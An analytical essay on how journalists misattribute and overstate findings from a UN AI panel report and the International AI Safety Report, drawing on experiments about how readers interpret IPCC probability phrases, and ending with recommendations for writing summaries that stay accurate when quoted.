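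News coverage attributes the report to the UN mainly in headlines. The clearest case is The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), because the Panel's members state that their report does not represent the UN's views. "UN report" is easier to defend, since the UN created the Panel and owns the copyright. That phrase appears in Moon's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Engadget, 2026), *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* (The Standard, Hong Kong) and *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* (The Citizen, South Africa). All four articles also mention the Panel, but people who see only the headlines will not know that.

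Most of the articles name the Panel as the author, with varying precision. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* calls it a "United Nations-backed panel", and IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) calls it "the UN's independent panel on AI". Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* is the most exact, because it explains that the General Assembly established the Panel. Xinhua was careful to attribute several statements to the press release instead of the report.

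Coverage also credits the chairs, and sometimes attributes a chair's words to the whole panel. Mila put its founder, Bengio, in its headline. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, a Reuters story, opens with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warning that there are no guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That sentence closely follows Bengio's own statement in the press release. In their executive summary, the Panel's members make two narrower claims. They write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. The difference is small, but the other 39 members did not put their names to Bengio's sentence.

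A few descriptions present agreement among the Panel's members as agreement among scientists in general. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) credits the experts with "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues. It also explains that the Panel's task includes recording disagreements, and it lists gaps in the Panel's evidence, so someone who reads the whole article gets a balanced picture. According to The National, the Panel required "a broad scientific consensus" before including a finding. The members claim only a broad consensus among the 40 of them, and a group of that size can agree on a question that still divides the wider field.

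The journalists may have taken this from co-chair Maria Ressa. In the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript of the launch, she calls the report's content "the minimum we all agree on". But the disclaimer states that no member is expected to endorse every point. Reporters could therefore reasonably give conflicting accounts of the report, depending on whether they relied on Ressa or the disclaimer.

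### Where the qualifications go missing

Descriptions of the findings change more than descriptions of the authors. For example, UN News, the UN's own news service, lists several of the Panel's warnings in *‘The science is here’* but leaves the word "if" out of one of them.

| The Panel's members wrote | Readers got |
|---|---|
| In one study, the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can do doubles every four to seven months | AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months" (Business Standard) |
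| "If this rate of improvement continues", AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks | AI agent systems "will soon complete" such tasks (UN News) |
| Agents may do knowledge work "with little or no human oversight" | Agents could soon work "with little or no human regulation" (The National) |
| AI can weaken "the shared reality required for public trust" | AI can weaken "public trust", inside quotation marks (The Standard) |

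The first change matters most because it turned a result about the length of some programming tasks in one study into a general law about the complexity of everything AI does. The third replaces a person who checks an agent's work with a body of law. The fourth is harmless, though it shows that even words in quotation marks may not be the authors' own.

"Soon" is also vague in the original. If agents could do tasks that take a person one working day (8 hours), the length of those tasks would have to double about 3.3 times to reach two working weeks (80 hours). That would take about 13 months at one doubling every four months, and about 23 months at one every seven. A minister planning a training programme would want to know which rate to expect and whether the trend will hold.

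The worst distortion in the sample is the Jerusalem Post headline *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which probably garbles Bengio's statement that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The page's code contains a different, accurate title for posts on Twitter.

Some readers also attribute recommendations to reports that make none. IISD writes that the Safety Report "recommends" layering several approaches to risk management and "calls for" strengthening critical infrastructure. The National writes that the UN report "urged governments" to cooperate and to invest in expertise. Both law firms in the sample, Wiggin and Covington (on its blog Inside Privacy), correctly tell readers that the Safety Report does not recommend specific policies.

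The misreading has some basis in the text. The Panel's members write that realising the full benefits of AI "requires good governance" and that closing certain gaps "requires sustained investment". Strictly, they are saying only what a country needs if it wants the benefits. But every government wants the benefits, so an official can reasonably read this as advice to invest.

In the United Nations transcript of the launch, about six of the ten reporters who asked questions either requested policy advice or assumed that the Panel gives it. One asked what concrete commitment the co-chairs would push for in Geneva, and another asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Ressa conceded that their answer might "sound like a cop-out", but said that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

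An AFP reporter compared the Panel with the IPCC and argued that describing the science of climate change had not worked, so many climate experts later began to give advice. Bengio replied that facts and preferences differ and that mixing them distorts the facts, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. This is a good reason for the Panel not to give advice, but journalists are likely to keep asking for it.

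At least one government has published its own conclusion alongside the findings. The Australian Department of Industry summarises the three ways in which Bengio and colleagues think AI could develop by 2030, then adds that this highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. The department does not mark this addition as its own view. The page is a small example of how officials use the Safety Report, and it does not show whether the findings influenced any decision.

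### What readers take "likely" to mean

The outside descriptions come from professional writers, but psychologists have also studied ordinary readers under controlled conditions, using the IPCC's reports on climate change. The IPCC's standard scale of likelihood phrases makes its writers consistent, but it helps readers only if they understand the phrases as the writers do.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that the authors could have meant. There were four groups:

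- The first read the sentences without any guidance.
- The second could open the official scale at any time by clicking a button.
- The third saw the official range beside each phrase, in the sentence itself.
- The fourth also saw a range beside each phrase, but a narrower one.

The table gives the official scale and the median estimates. The "words only" column combines the first two groups, and the "words and numbers" column combines the other two.

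| Phrase | Official meaning | Words only | Words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | – | – |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | – | – |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | – | – |

A dash means that the phrase was not among the four Budescu and colleagues compared. The typical reader who saw no numbers took "very unlikely" to mean a chance of one in three, the same as "unlikely". Readers took phrases at both ends of the scale to mean something closer to the middle, so dramatic findings seemed less certain than the authors intended and remote possibilities seemed more probable. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" could mean less than 70%. A minister who read it that way, and who would pay for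 flood defences only if the chance of a flood was above 75%, would refuse the money even though the authors meant a chance above 90%.

The official scale helped little when readers had to look it up. Only 3% of readers without guidance gave a range for "very likely" that fell wholly within the official one, compared with 6% of those who had a button to look up the scale. Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better, and the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

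Several of the experiment's "unlikely" sentences contain a double negative, such as one about heat waves being very unlikely not to become more frequent, and some volunteers may have lost track of what they were estimating. The significance test also appears to count each volunteer's answers on the four phrases as if they came from four different people, since the published statistic does not otherwise fit the percentages. This would make the result look more certain than it is.

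A much larger study found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the study, which Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They repeated the earlier work in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. People in every sample read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Participants who saw numbers beside the phrases interpreted them more as the IPCC intended and distinguished them better. The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters because governments read this UN report in several languages.

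Another remedy is to change the scale to fit the readers. Many organisations have dictionaries of probability terms, but Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that these vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few. They worked out what Americans normally mean by four of the phrases and moved the boundaries accordingly. According to Budescu, about 40% of answers from Australia and Britain fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the official scale. Part of this gain probably comes from widening the categories at the ends of the scale, which also makes those categories less informative.

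Some IPCC authors doubted that policymakers, their main audience, misunderstood the probability terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. He argued that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and that none had "raised any serious objection". Officials who negotiate climate texts may well know the scale better than volunteers in Illinois do. But someone who reads "very likely" as 70% has no reason to object, since the sentence makes sense to them. Budescu and colleagues call this an illusion of communication.

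The IPCC amended its guidelines partly because of the 2009 paper, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, whose author has worked with Budescu. In 2016, however, Budescu was still asking the IPCC to print a numerical range beside every phrase.

Both AI reports contain probability words of this kind. On their page of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI adoption rates in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%". The 10% is the adoption rate, and readers have to guess how sure the authors are that the rate is below that. The phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", in the UN Panel's executive summary, is vaguer. "May" is not on the IPCC's scale, and the summary does not define it, so one reader could take it to mean 1% and another 50%.

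The summary doesn't define "catastrophic outcomes" either. Budescu and colleagues warn that people who read a probability word the same way can still disagree about a forecast because they picture different events. They found a hint of this in their own data. Volunteers read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold days than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level, though other differences between the sentences could explain that.

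### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Authors may avoid numbers and ranges because they fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of which repeated an earlier test using methods registered publicly in advance. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, the main result is that when communicators state uncertainty in numbers, people sensibly become less confident in the figure but do not lose trust in its source.

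Van der Bles also says, in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, that journalists report estimates with major uncertainties "as absolutes" and that people may react badly if they later feel misled. For example, Business Standard reported the doubling time of AI agents' tasks without its qualifications.

The result supports giving ranges for measured quantities, such as the number of people who use AI each week. It gives weaker support for using ranges in forecasts of catastrophe, because the experiments were about facts and numbers about the present. Readers may respond differently to an uncertain chance of losing control of AI.

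Readers can trust a report and still not pay attention to it. Ressa told reporters at the launch that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose to loud ones. Bengio said that most people want to hear a single story about how AI will develop, whereas the evidence allows several. Both may be right even if hedging does not reduce trust. Much also depends on presentation. Two newspapers ran Reuters stories on the UN report, one with a headline about catastrophic risks and the other with a headline about enormous potential benefits and big risks.

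### How to test the AI reports themselves

None of these experiments used either AI report, so they do not show whether readers notice a disclaimer, trust a finding more if a government or a university is behind it, or how they react when they learn that the experts disagree. Answering each question would require an experiment that changes only one feature and keeps the text the same.

For example, researchers could give people the executive summary of the UN report in two versions that differ by one sentence about who wrote it. Everyone would then answer the question "Who decided what this report says?" Suppose that 40% answer correctly without the sentence and 50% with it. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

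16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two shares (0.45) and *d* is the difference between them (0.10), which gives 16 × 0.2475 / 0.01, or 396 people per group. If the sentence helped only half as much, each group would need nearly four times as many. Researchers could recruit either number from the public, but recruiting 800 officials, the readers the authors care about most, would be much harder. Researchers might have to settle for detecting only a larger effect, or show each official several summaries.

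The same design could compare sources by placing "the UN", "a UN panel of 40 experts" or "a university" above identical findings. The researchers should measure trust and understanding separately, because a famous name might make readers more confident in a finding without helping them understand it.

### Three changes that the evidence supports

The strongest evidence is for putting numbers beside probability words in the same sentence. An AI assessment could print "likely (66% to 90%)" wherever its authors can defend such a range, and a narrower range where the evidence allows. The width of the range affects how readers interpret the words. In the 2009 experiment, the typical volunteer who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" thought the authors' meaning could vary by 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for the typical volunteer who saw the official range.

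On many questions about AI, report authors will have no defensible probability range, or will disagree about it. They should then say that they cannot give a probability, and explain why. If they write only "may", readers still have to guess a number, and Budescu and colleagues suspect that these guesses often vary more than the authors' own opinions. Authors should also define an event before giving it a probability.

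The second change is for the summary, as well as the front matter, to state who wrote the report. The evidence for this is indirect. In the 2009 experiment, a scale that readers had to look up helped much less than numbers in the sentence, and a disclaimer on another page may also help less. The summary also circulates separately from the full report. At the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered its executive summary as a separate file in six languages but the full report only in English and French.

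In the full UN report, the disclaimer is two pages before the executive summary, and the summary does not mention the 40 members. One sentence there would be enough: "The 40 members of the Panel wrote this report, and it does not represent the views of the United Nations." Bengio and colleagues describe the authorship in their executive summary, but the only number of experts they give there is "over 100". It is not surprising that Inside Privacy says over 100 experts wrote the report, as the organisers' press release also did.

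The third change is to write summary sentences that remain accurate when quoted alone. This recommendation is based on the sample of descriptions, not on an experiment. "If this rate of improvement continues" was easy to remove because it is a separate clause at the start of the sentence, and the rest is a complete and much bolder claim. A safer version would put the limits into the main clause: "In one study, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months." A journalist would have to rewrite that sentence to make it bolder.

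An editor can check a summary by reading each sentence on its own, then again without its opening clause, and rewriting any that become false or much stronger. This will make the summary a little duller, and some journalists will quote the press release instead, so the press office has to apply the same check.
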